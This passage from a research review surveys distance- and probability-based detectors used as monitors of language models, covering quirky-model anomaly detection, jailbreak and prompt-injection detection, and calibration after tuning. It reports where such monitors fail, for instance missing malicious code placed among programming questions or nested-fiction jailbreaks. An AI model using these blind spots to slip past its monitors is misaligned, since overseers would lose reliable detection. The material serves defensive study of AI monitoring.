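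The experiments also show that filtering out unfamiliar texts did not improve average translation quality. On texts about new subjects, the translations had an average BLEU score of 43.3, where BLEU measures overlap with a human translation. The Mahalanobis distance removed 63% of these texts, and the rest averaged 43.1, so it had not picked out the bad translations. The Rainproof version with a reference set also removed 63%, but the average fell to 37.4 because it had mostly removed texts that the model translated well.

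### Distance from helpful conversations

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt by Anthropic to detect harmful requests by distance. The company collected two sets of conversations, one in which crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and another in which they tried to provoke harmful responses. The researchers fitted a Gaussian to the model's features on the helpfulness prompts alone, then tested whether prompts from the other set were farther from that distribution.

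With no classes to work with, Bai and colleagues needed a new background term for the relative distance. They used the same data with the correlations removed:

s(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) − (z − μ)ᵀ Σ_diag⁻¹ (z − μ)

where Σ_diag keeps only the variance of each feature. They call this the simplified relative Mahalanobis distance. It responds to unusual combinations of features. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The point (1, 1) follows the correlation and scores 1.1 − 2 = −0.9. The point (1, −1) has equally ordinary values but combines them in an unusual way, and it scores 10 − 2 = 8. If all the features are uncorrelated, every input scores 0.

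The simplified distance beat the ordinary Mahalanobis distance at every layer and model size tested. Detection improved with model size, and in large models the middle layers worked best. The best AUROC was about 0.85, from the middle of a model with 52 billion parameters.

The researchers then tried outlier exposure, which means showing the detector a few OOD examples. They trained a linear classifier on the features to separate the helpfulness prompts from ten harmful prompts, which they repeated until the two classes were equal in size. AUROC on the largest model rose to 0.94. A model with 13 million parameters, about 4,000 times smaller, reached 0.86 with the same ten examples, slightly higher than the largest model had scored without them.

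This strongly supports collecting examples of harm and weakens the case for a detector that needs none. After outlier exposure, the detector is in effect a small guard model. The ten examples also came from the same collection as the harmful test prompts, so part of the gain may be the artefact that Lee and Kang found in fitted image detectors. The collection may have helped the original distance too, because people trying to provoke a model write about different subjects and in a different tone from people asking for help. A detector can use those differences to separate the two groups without detecting harm. Bai and colleagues saw it as an advantage that the distance could catch any prompt unlike the helpfulness data. That is an advantage for a narrow assistant, such as one that should only discuss code, but it causes false alarms for a general assistant.

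### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Distances can also be used to look for acceptable-looking answers that a model gives for the wrong reason, for instance because it has learned what its supervisors like to hear. Mechanistic anomaly detection does this by looking inside the network for signs that it is producing an answer differently from usual. The detector learns what is usual from a trusted set of examples.

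In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) built models with a known anomaly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt named a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it named one like "Bob". The tasks included arithmetic, city populations and judging sentiment. The trusted set contained only easy questions with four Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with twelve other names of each type, and a detector had to give the Bob-like prompts higher scores than the Alice-like ones.

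The team compared several internal measurements and several scores. The table gives average AUROCs for detectors fitted using only trusted data. Local outlier factor, which is related to the nearest-neighbour score, compares the density of examples around a given example with the density around its neighbours. Attribution estimates how much altering parts of the network's activity would change the answer. A sparse autoencoder breaks the features down into a larger set, only a few of which are active at once. The detector counts active features that were never active on the trusted data.

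| Measurement | Score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Mahalanobis | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Features | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Count of new features | not reported | 0.74 |

The choice of score made little difference. Across tasks and layers, results from the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those from the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those from the count of new features. If the features don't separate the two groups, a more sophisticated distance measure is unlikely to help.

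The task mattered much more. The next table gives AUROCs by task, averaged over the detectors and for the best one.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
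| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Llama hadn't properly learned to behave differently for Bob on the hemisphere and science questions, which explains some of the failures, since there was little to detect. But it had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, and the average detector was still no better than chance on those. The science and population data were also flawed because the correct answers were nearly all "true" in one part and "false" in another.

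Two further results suggest that the detectors responded to the prompt as much as to the faulty reasoning. Detection was usually easier in an earlier version with a single name for each character, probably because the name alone revealed the anomaly. The Mahalanobis distance also did slightly better on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.83 on Mistral) than on those where their answers differed (0.79), so it detected Bob in the prompt even when his presence did no harm.

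Johnston and colleagues also tried Bai and colleagues' simplified relative distance in preliminary experiments but dropped it because it did worse than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Unlike Bai and colleagues, they did not see better detection on the more capable model, though two models are too few to establish a trend. They conclude that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low. None of the faulty answers was harmful, so the study tests whether distance detects unusual processing, not whether it detects unsafe text.

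### Using every layer

Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 do not require choosing a single layer. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, measure how the features of the prompt's last token change from each layer to the next. They compute a Mahalanobis distance for each layer, ignoring correlations between features, then combine these distances using a second Mahalanobis distance that accounts for correlations between layers. The reference set has only 200 ordinary examples, and the detector needs no examples of attacks.

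On four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the detector flagged 92% to 100% of one family of role-play jailbreaks. When the researchers removed the jailbreak wording and left only the harmful requests, it flagged 27% on Llama 3 8B and 92% on Qwen2.5 14B. They take the 92% as a sign that the larger model distinguishes harmful content. That may be right, but the reference examples came from a different collection, so differences in style could account for some of it. The researchers set the threshold to flag 10% of ordinary inputs, but it flagged 12% to 16% of them in tests on models with hidden triggers.

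Min and colleagues' tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model has to process, show more clearly what the distance measures. The detector caught every inserted instruction to do a different but harmless task, and all malicious code inserted into emails. When the same kind of code appeared among programming questions, it caught 43% on Llama 3 and between 88% and 100% on the other models. On Llama 3, then, a harmless instruction in an unusual place was easier to detect than malicious code surrounded by other code. Longer inputs did not get higher scores, so length does not explain this result.

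Other detectors add harmful examples to the reference data. *TrajGuard* (2026) fits one Gaussian to benign features and another to malicious ones, and uses held-out jailbreaks to choose eight layers. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) ranks benign and malicious reference prompts by their distance from a new prompt and tracks how the ranks change across layers. Jailbreaks start closer to the malicious prompts and move toward the benign ones in deeper layers. A detector that used only a deep layer could therefore miss a successful jailbreak.

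In *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a classifier on labelled normal and abnormal examples, using the few layers where the two differ most. Its average accuracy was 97% on jailbreaks and 83% on hallucinations. The same features can evidently support good jailbreak detection when a detector can learn from labels which differences matter. A detector that only measures distance from ordinary text has no such labels, so it has to treat all differences as potentially relevant.

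## Scoring a whole generated text

An answer of 500 tokens contains 500 predictions, each with its own probabilities and features. A monitor has to reduce these to one number to compare the answer with a threshold. The second premise of the argument for transfer is that the signal is still present after this step. Token probabilities often don't provide that signal, because a model can write unusual or harmful text with high confidence. Features work better, especially when the detector does more than average them.

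### Perplexity

The surprise of a token is −log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}), where x is the prompt and y_t is the token at step t. By the chain rule, the surprises of all the tokens add up to minus the log of the whole text's probability. Perplexity is the exponential of their average over the T tokens:

PPL(y | x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}))

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have surprises of 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30. The average is 1.54 and the perplexity is 4.6, the same as if the model had chosen evenly among 4.6 tokens at each step.

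This makes perplexity the counterpart of MSP for a whole text. With greedy decoding, where the system always picks the most likely token, perplexity is the exponential of the average −log MSP.

Dividing by T removes most of the effect of length, but *Language Model Cascades* (2024) warns that averaging can over-correct, so that short answers are scored as more uncertain than long ones. The average is also an unreliable measure of quality, because confidence scores for whole texts remain poorly calibrated even after this correction (*UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, 2025).

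### Mean, maximum, last token or window

Suppose that 495 tokens of a 500-token answer each have a surprise of 0.5 (a probability of about 0.61) and the other five each have a surprise of 10 (a probability of about 0.00005). The mean surprise is (495 × 0.5 + 5 × 10)/500 = 0.595, compared with 0.5 without the five unusual tokens. Those tokens therefore raise perplexity only from 1.65 to 1.81. The perplexities of ordinary answers could easily differ by more than that. The table compares four ways of combining these invented surprises.

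| Score | No unusual tokens | Five in a row | Five spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Maximum | 0.50 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Last token | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Highest mean of any 8 tokens | 0.50 | 6.44 | 1.69 |

The maximum surprise can reveal a single unusual token anywhere in the text, but that token may be only a rare surname or a typing error. If one harmless token in a thousand has a surprise of 10 or more, a 50-token answer has a 5% chance of containing one and a 500-token answer has a 39% chance. A threshold that suits short answers will therefore flag many harmless long ones.

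A windowed score responds strongly to several unusual tokens close together and weakly to isolated ones, but the developer has to guess how long a suspicious passage will be. The last token's probability is nearly useless as a score for the whole text. Its features are more useful because the network computes them from all the text up to that token, so they may retain information about an earlier passage.

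*Language Model Cascades* similarly notes that a model answering a factual question may be rightly confident about articles and other grammatical words, while the uncertainty that matters is in the names. A mean gives every token the same weight. To give the names more weight, a developer has to know which tokens matter, as Minut and colleagues did when they scored only the tokens containing the answer.

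### Why open-ended text weakens the signal

As with MSP, a good wedding toast can look uncertain because many wordings are acceptable. Sampling adds variation unrelated to safety. If a model gives "Friends" a probability of 0.6 and "Everyone" 0.4 as the first word, the surprise is 0.51 or 0.92 depending on which word is drawn. Over a long answer these differences mostly cancel out, but the score still measures how many ways the model could have continued.

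*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) shows that when a model generates a long text from its own probabilities, the log of the text's perplexity is very likely to be close to the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions. For example, if a model splits its probability evenly between two tokens at every step, the perplexity is exactly 2 whichever tokens it picks. A dangerous answer and a harmless one generated with the same average entropy will therefore have about the same perplexity.

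Each generated token becomes part of the input for the next step, so once a model has written "Dear customer, we have noticed unusual", "activity" is very likely to follow. Suppose safety training has lowered the probability of a fraudulent letter's first token to 0.02, but each of the other 199 tokens has a probability of 0.8. The perplexity of the letter is only 1.27. A harmless toast whose tokens each have a probability of 0.4 has a perplexity of 2.5, so a detector that flags high perplexity would pass the letter and flag the toast.

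This problem is worst when the monitor uses the same model that wrote the text. A second model might assign the letter a lower probability, but fraudulent letters are mostly ordinary prose, so the second model could also assign them a high probability.

### Summaries and translations

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jie Ren, Jiaming Luo and others at Google, tested perplexity on two tasks more constrained than open conversation. For the first, the team trained a model called PEGASUS to summarise BBC news articles. The near-OOD data came from other news publishers, and the far-OOD data were Reddit stories, forum threads and casual dialogues.

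To compute a distance, the team averaged the decoder's final-layer features over all the tokens of a summary. They fitted one Gaussian to the features of 10,000 reference summaries of BBC articles. For the relative Mahalanobis distance, they also fitted a background Gaussian to the features of summaries that the model generated from a broad collection of web pages. A text therefore gets a high score if it looks more like a summary of a random web page than a summary of BBC news.

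The table gives AUROCs for scores computed on the generated summaries. The MSP row averages the probabilities of the generated tokens, and the energy row averages their energy scores.

| Detector | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| MSP | 0.343 | 0.616 | 0.877 | 0.826 |
| Energy score | 0.460 | 0.592 | 0.960 | 0.981 |
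| Mahalanobis distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

On CNN/DailyMail articles, all three probability and logit scores were below 0.5, so the model tended to be more confident on unfamiliar articles than on familiar ones. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted", which has nothing to do with the story. Such a stock sentence could well have low perplexity, though the experiment doesn't measure how much this explains the higher confidence. The features still showed that the summaries were unusual.

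The distances did well partly because the reference set was narrow, with one publisher and one style of summary, and because the web pages gave the relative distance a sample of other text. The ordinary distance also seems to depend on details of the setup. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CNN/DailyMail test with the same type of model and got an AUROC of only 0.63 for the ordinary distance on summaries, although the relative distance again did well, at 0.93. One possible reason is that the Google team fitted its Gaussian to the reference summaries, while Hofmann and colleagues used features from the model's own output.

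For the second task, the Google team trained a model to translate English into French and tested it on legal, medical and religious texts, software manuals, film subtitles and other material. Relative distance worked well on most of these, with AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.96 for religious texts, software manuals and subtitles. On legal text, all nine scores tested, including relative distance and two that estimate translation quality, failed, with AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.51. This is probably because 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal test set also appeared in the training data, more than for any other test set.

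This failure was harmless for a developer who cares about mistakes, because the model translated the legal text better than held-out text from its training distribution (BLEU scores of 53.8 and 41.8). The legal text was OOD by origin, but it was mostly text the model could handle. The same failure is serious for unsafe text, which can also share its vocabulary with ordinary text.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity should work better on translation than on summarisation because a source sentence has fewer acceptable translations than an article has good summaries. In their tests, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.64 on summaries and 0.72 on translations. The Mahalanobis distance on the output features scored slightly lower on translations, at 0.71.

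The Google team's 2022 results don't fit this explanation, although it makes sense. On the same eight translation test sets, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.46. For software texts it was 0.34, compared with 0.91 in the later study by Hofmann and colleagues, and for subtitles it was 0.36, compared with 0.91. Both teams used the same architecture and training data, but the Google team trained for 2 million steps and Hofmann and colleagues for 100,000. Whatever caused the difference, perplexity ranked the same kind of text in opposite directions on two very similar models. Chen and colleagues found such reversals for first-token confidence, and averaging over a whole text evidently doesn't prevent them.

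Perplexity was more useful for predicting quality on familiar text. The Google team asked people to rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets. The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the summaries matched the ranking from those ratings, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Signs are set so that higher is better.

| Score | BBC articles | Dialogues | All four datasets |
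|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance | 0.053 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

The team combined the two scores by adding each summary's percentile rank for perplexity to its percentile rank for distance. Perplexity helped separate good summaries of BBC articles from bad ones, while the distance was nearly useless on those articles. The distance worked better on the dialogues and across all the datasets. These results support using more than one score, but even the combined ranking agreed only moderately with people's ratings, and none of the ratings concerned harm.

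### OOD scores for wrong answers

In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) adapted two newer image detectors to language models. They used the detectors to find hallucinations, which they define as incorrect answers of any kind. They name three obstacles to adapting image detectors: the statistics of the training data are usually unavailable, the vocabulary is far larger than an image classifier's set of labels, and language models sample their output.

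The first obstacle affects both detectors, because each needs the average feature vector of the training data. NCI, short for "neural collapse-inspired", measures how closely the current features z point in the direction of the top token's output embedding w:

s = w · (z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖

where μ is the average. Developers often keep their training data private, and even an open collection may be too large to process. Liu and colleagues therefore replace μ with the point in feature space where the logits vary least across the vocabulary, which they compute from the output layer alone. On a set of common-sense questions, this gave an AUROC of 0.661 with Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 0.628 for an average taken from the benchmark's training questions and 0.632 for perplexity.

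Llama 3.2 3B has no bias terms in its output layer, so the substitute for μ is zero, and NCI is the top logit divided by the length of the feature vector. NCI then has the same problem as the energy score, because adding the same vector to every output embedding changes NCI without changing any of the model's probabilities.

The second detector, fDBD, avoids this problem by using only differences between tokens. It measures how far the features would have to move before a different token became the most likely one. For each alternative token, this distance is approximately the gap between its logit and the top token's, divided by the distance between their output embeddings. If the top token has a logit of 10 and a close rival has a logit of 9, with embeddings 2 apart, the distance is 0.5. For an irrelevant token with a logit of 1 and an embedding 3 away from the top token's, the distance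 is 3. The detector averages these distances over the alternatives and divides by ‖z − μ‖. A small result suggests uncertainty.

Most tokens in a vocabulary of more than 100,000 are irrelevant alternatives, and including them could obscure the effect of the likely ones. Liu and colleagues therefore tried using only the k most likely alternatives, which raised AUROC only slightly. On the common-sense questions, it was 0.692 with 1,000 alternatives, 0.686 with one and 0.682 with the whole vocabulary.

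Sampling also had little effect on detection, even though both detectors score the most likely token when the system picks another. They then average the scores over all the steps of the answer. At temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, average AUROC stayed between 0.68 and 0.69 for fDBD and between 0.66 and 0.68 for NCI. Liu and colleagues argue that an unlikely token usually leads the model into uncertain states afterwards, which the average reflects. However, the test questions had definite answers, and an unlikely but acceptable turn in a story need not lead to more uncertainty.

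The next table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers with greedy decoding. The fDBD column uses the whole vocabulary.

| Model and questions | Perplexity | MSP | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, common sense | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, school maths | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, common misconceptions | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, common sense | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
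| Qwen2.5 7B, school maths | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 32B, common sense | 0.58 | not reported | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 32B, school maths | 0.77 | not reported | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The new detectors usually beat perplexity, but only modestly, and they added only about 2% to the time per token. MSP did no better than guessing on Qwen2.5 but fairly well on Llama. Liu and colleagues warn that the new detectors' advantage can shrink on trivia questions, where right and wrong answers are often only a few tokens long.

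This is good evidence that some detectors built for image classifiers can help find mistakes in generated text, but not that they can find harmful text. A good detector of mistakes should not flag accurate instructions for stealing a car, so making the score better at detecting hallucinations could even make it less useful for safety.

### Pooling token features

AP-OOD (attention pooling for out-of-distribution detection) addresses a problem with averaging token features, which can erase the difference between ID and OOD texts. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with texts that have two tokens each and two features per token. Each ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1). Each OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages are close to (0, 0), so a Mahalanobis distance on the averages can't separate the two groups, even though no OOD token resembles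 any ID token.

AP-OOD gives more weight to tokens whose features point in certain learned directions. For a direction w, it takes the dot product of w with each token's features, multiplies the results by a constant β and applies softmax to get one weight per token. It then computes the weighted average of the dot products. For example, suppose w = (1, 1), β = 1, and the two tokens of an ID text have dot products of 2 and −2. Their weights are 0.982 and 0.018, so the average is 1.93. If both tokens of an OOD text have a dot product of 0, their average is 0. The detector subtracts the value for the reference set, here 1.93, and squares the difference, which gives 0 for the ID text and 3.7 for the OOD text. The full score sums these squared differences over many directions.

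The constant β moves the score between a mean and a maximum. At β = 0, every token has the same weight and the method reduces to an ordinary distance on averaged features. At very large β, only the token with the highest dot product counts. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the directions to make the distances small on reference texts, with a penalty that stops the directions from shrinking to zero.

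On the features of generated summaries, AP-OOD had an average AUROC of 0.96 over four OOD datasets, compared with 0.86 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.64 for perplexity. Its miss rate was 16%, compared with 42% for the Mahalanobis distance. A separate comparison of β values supports the explanation, since the average AUROC rose from 0.85 with β = 0 to 0.96 with β = 0.5. AP-OOD did much worse on translation, with an AUROC of 0.77 and a miss rate of 70%.

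The detector needs no OOD examples for training, but Hofmann and colleagues chose β and the number of directions by testing on a separate collection of web text, and an operator would need a similar collection. The weights also do little to explain why a text was flagged, because when the researchers examined the most heavily weighted tokens, they found it hard to trace a text's score to any particular token or small group of tokens.

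They also tested Pythia 160M, a small general-purpose language model of the same basic type as current assistants. One OOD set contained posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.35 on these posts, so it tended to rate them as more familiar than the reference text. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.65 and AP-OOD 0.88. When set to raise few false alarms, however, AP-OOD missed 88% of the posts and perplexity missed 73%. The model read these posts rather than generating them, and nobody labelled them as harmful or harmless for this test.

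### Scoring text while the model writes it

If a system shows each word to the user as it is generated, a score for the complete answer comes too late to block unsafe text. *TrajGuard* instead scores the features at every step of generation. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the features to the benign region minus the squared distance to the malicious region, so a positive score means the features are closer to the malicious region.

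Scores for single tokens are noisy, so the method smooths them. In each of eight layers, it discards extreme values from the last eight tokens' scores and averages the rest, then averages across the layers. It then takes a moving average, which combines the new value with the previous result, and raises an alarm only if the result stays at or above a threshold for three steps in a row. For example, suppose the moving average weights the two equally, the threshold is 5, and the incoming value jumps from 0 to 8 and stays there. The moving average goes to 4, 6, 7 and 7.5, and the alarm comes at the fourth step. If the incoming value instead returns to 0 after one step, the moving average goes to 4, 2 and 1, and there is no alarm.

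An alarm pauses generation, and a language model then judges whether the prompt and the partial answer are safe. In the main tests, the judge was the same model that was writing the answer. If the judge approves the text, the score resets and generation continues.

*TrajGuard* found that features at the end of a jailbreak prompt often overlapped with those of benign prompts, then moved toward the malicious region as the model wrote its answer. The shift happened almost immediately on Vicuna 7B but took more than 37 tokens on Llama 2 7B. The feedback that makes harmful text predictable can therefore help a feature detector, because each harmful sentence gives the network more harmful content to represent. But the detector has to locate the malicious region. *TrajGuard* estimates the benign and malicious regions from 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions, so it depends on labelled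 harmful examples, unlike perplexity and AP-OOD.

*TrajGuard* reduced the average share of successful attacks from about 65% to 5% across four models and twelve kinds of jailbreak. Detection usually took 18 to 33 tokens, but it took about 86 for DeepInception, an attack that hides the request inside nested fictional scenes. The guard model Qwen3Guard did nearly as well even though it checked only the prompts, allowing 7% to 9% of attacks depending on the target model. On Mistral 7B, it allowed slightly fewer attacks than *TrajGuard* (9% versus 10%).

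Much of the system's precision comes from the judge. Without it, the false positive rate on benign requests rose by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the full system. Running the judge alone every 40 tokens also kept the increase to 1.0 points, but added about 750 milliseconds per answer, compared with 190 for the full system. On this evidence, the distance score is most useful as a fast way to decide when to call the judge. The score triggered the judge 0.06 times per request on general instructions and 0.47 times on safe questions about sensitive subjects, so it evidently still flags some harmless answers because their topic is sensitive.

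## What counts as in-distribution for an instruction-tuned model

Choosing a reference set is usually simple for an image classifier, because its training images define what counts as in-distribution. An assistant is trained on pretraining text, then on instruction-tuning data and human feedback, and its operator may have other collections to compare with. Detectors for whole texts have used reference sets as different as summaries of BBC articles and thousands of benign instructions. The third premise of the argument for transfer requires a reference distribution that suits the purpose and that the developer can sample.

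Researchers have no agreed definition of in-distribution for instruction-tuned models. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) define it by the dataset for the task at hand and ignore the pretraining data. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue that the field has to rethink the term because of the move to large general-purpose models.

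### Five possible reference distributions

| Reference distribution | Who can sample it | Harmful text in it | What "unfamiliar" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The developer, or anyone if the data are public | Yes | Rare in the documents the model learned from |
| Instruction-tuning data | The developer, or anyone if the data are public | Harmful requests, mostly with refusals | Unlike the exchanges the developer chose as examples |
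| Curated safe corpus | Whoever compiles it | Little, if the curators are careful | Unlike anything the curators included |
| A guard model's training data | The guard's developer, or anyone if the data are public | Yes, with labels | Unlike the examples the guard learned to judge |
| A service's past traffic | The operator | Probably some | Unusual for this service |

Suppose a user asks how to open a front-door lock without the key. The question is familiar relative to pretraining text, because the web has many lock-picking guides. Outsiders usually can't check this for a particular model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the pretraining data only as a mix of publicly available and licensed data, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, a transparency assessment of GPT-4, lists even the data's licences as undisclosed. NCI needs only an estimate of one training statistic, but that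 estimate wouldn't show whether the data include lock-picking guides. The data almost certainly include more dangerous material, since an early version of GPT-4 answered a question about making a bomb with an overview of possible steps, which it had probably learned in pretraining.

The instruction-tuning data may well include the lock question as an example of a request to refuse. In that case, the question and a refusal are both in-distribution, but a response that gives working instructions is not. A detector that uses this data as its reference set should therefore score the request and response together. During training from human feedback, the model may also write unsafe responses that earn a low reward, so the developer did not necessarily approve all the text that occurred in training.

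A tenant who is locked out has a good reason to ask how to break in, but the question is unfamiliar relative to a safe corpus whose curators left out everything about break-ins. Filtering can remove many ordinary prompts. To compare GPT-4 with its predecessor, OpenAI collected users' prompts and dropped those with sexual content, hate speech or personal information, as well as prompts that were short or very common, such as "Hello, ChatGPT!". That made sense for comparing models, but a detector that used the remaining prompts as its reference set might flag a question about contraception, or a greeting.

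A guard model's training data probably include questions about locks, some labeled "safe" and some "unsafe". An input unlike anything in those data may be harmless or harmful, so its unfamiliarity is mainly a reason to distrust the guard's verdict. Inputs this unfamiliar to existing guards are hard to find, so *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) trains its own guards on a restricted dataset.

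If in-distribution means similar to a service's past traffic, the lock question is in-distribution for a locksmiths' supplier but not for a recipe service, which can reasonably flag it as off-topic. A general assistant has probably received the question many times, along with plenty of harmful ones, and a jailbreak gets closer to past traffic as more people use it.

For a narrow service, past traffic seems the best choice of in-distribution data. For a general assistant, instruction-tuning data come closest to describing approved behaviour, but they are useful only if the model's probabilities or features reflect that approval.

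### What tuning does to token probabilities

Pretraining trains a model to match how often each token follows a given text, so its probabilities roughly track frequency in the training documents. After instruction tuning and training from human feedback, the probabilities reflect how likely the assistant is to write a given response. "No idea, mate" is common on web forums, but a tuned assistant would rarely write it.

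Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured this change in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* by comparing a model's average surprisal (negative log probability) on text it generates with its average surprisal on human text. They used Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions. The two averages should be equal if the model imitates human text well. In base models (pretrained only), surprisal on generated text was too high and rose as the text got longer. Instruction tuning lowered surprisal on generated text and raised it on human text. The effect was larger in larger Qwen2.5 models, but this did not hold in every model family.

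To a perplexity-based detector, a tuned model's own answers look more familiar and ordinary human writing looks less familiar, whether or not either is safe. An operator who sets a threshold on human-written responses would probably set it too high for generated ones.

The change is greatest at the start of a response. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token. It can be read as the number of equally likely next steps. Tuning usually cut it by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and in some cases from about 12 to 1.2 at the first positions. First-token confidence is therefore close to its maximum for most prompts, because there are so few plausible openings. This fits the Llama 2 7B example, where an ordinary prompt and a jailbreak both had top probabilities above 0.9999.

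One explanation, known as the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that tuning is largely about style and mostly teaches a model to select from the formats and abilities it already has. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) supports this view. If this is right, text that is unfamiliar to a tuned model is often just text in a different style.

### Calibration before and after tuning

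A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. The GPT-4 report compared the model before and after post-training on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The pretrained model's confidence in each option closely matched how often that option was correct, but post-training made the match much worse.

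Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on six newer models and separated the effect of tuning from the effect of the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. To calculate expected calibration error, they sorted predictions into ten confidence bands and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of predictions. If a model gives 100 options a probability of 0.8 and 60 are correct, the gap in that band is 0.2.

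| Model | Base | Tuned, no chat format | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised the error by 0.13 on average and the chat format added another 0.03, even though accuracy improved. The team also asked the models how likely a given answer was to be correct. The models expressed more confidence when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's. The difference averaged 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of "true", and 27 points when the models chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". A monitor that asks a model to judge a response could therefore get a different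 score depending on which turn contains the response.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why pretraining produces calibrated models. If a model were 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60%, it could reduce its next-token loss by lowering the probability of its top answers. This change is easy to learn, so pretraining should make it. Training that rewards preferred responses creates no comparable pressure to correct overconfidence.

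They tested this in more than 650 evaluations on maths and factual questions. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while many tuned models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, a version with only supervised instruction tuning stayed better calibrated than one that was then also trained on preferences. Reasoning step by step before answering, as many current assistants do, also worsened calibration on maths questions, even in base models.

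However, supervised tuning may harm calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports overconfidence after instruction tuning regardless of the tuning dataset, and suggests this may be because the test questions are OOD relative to that dataset. This explanation is compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, which predicts calibration only on data like the training data. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) points to another possible cause, that the features become less diverse, which would also affect distance detectors. Benchmarks probably contribute too. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, most of them score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who optimise for them reward confident guessing.

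As with MSP on images, poorly calibrated confidence can still rank examples well. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), fine-tuning on a specific task sometimes made average token probability a better guide to which answers to reject. On a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect, its score rose from 0.09 to 0.37 for translation between English and Afrikaans and from 0.06 to 0.35 for reading comprehension, but stayed near zero for school maths. These tests don't cover general instruction tuning or harmful output.

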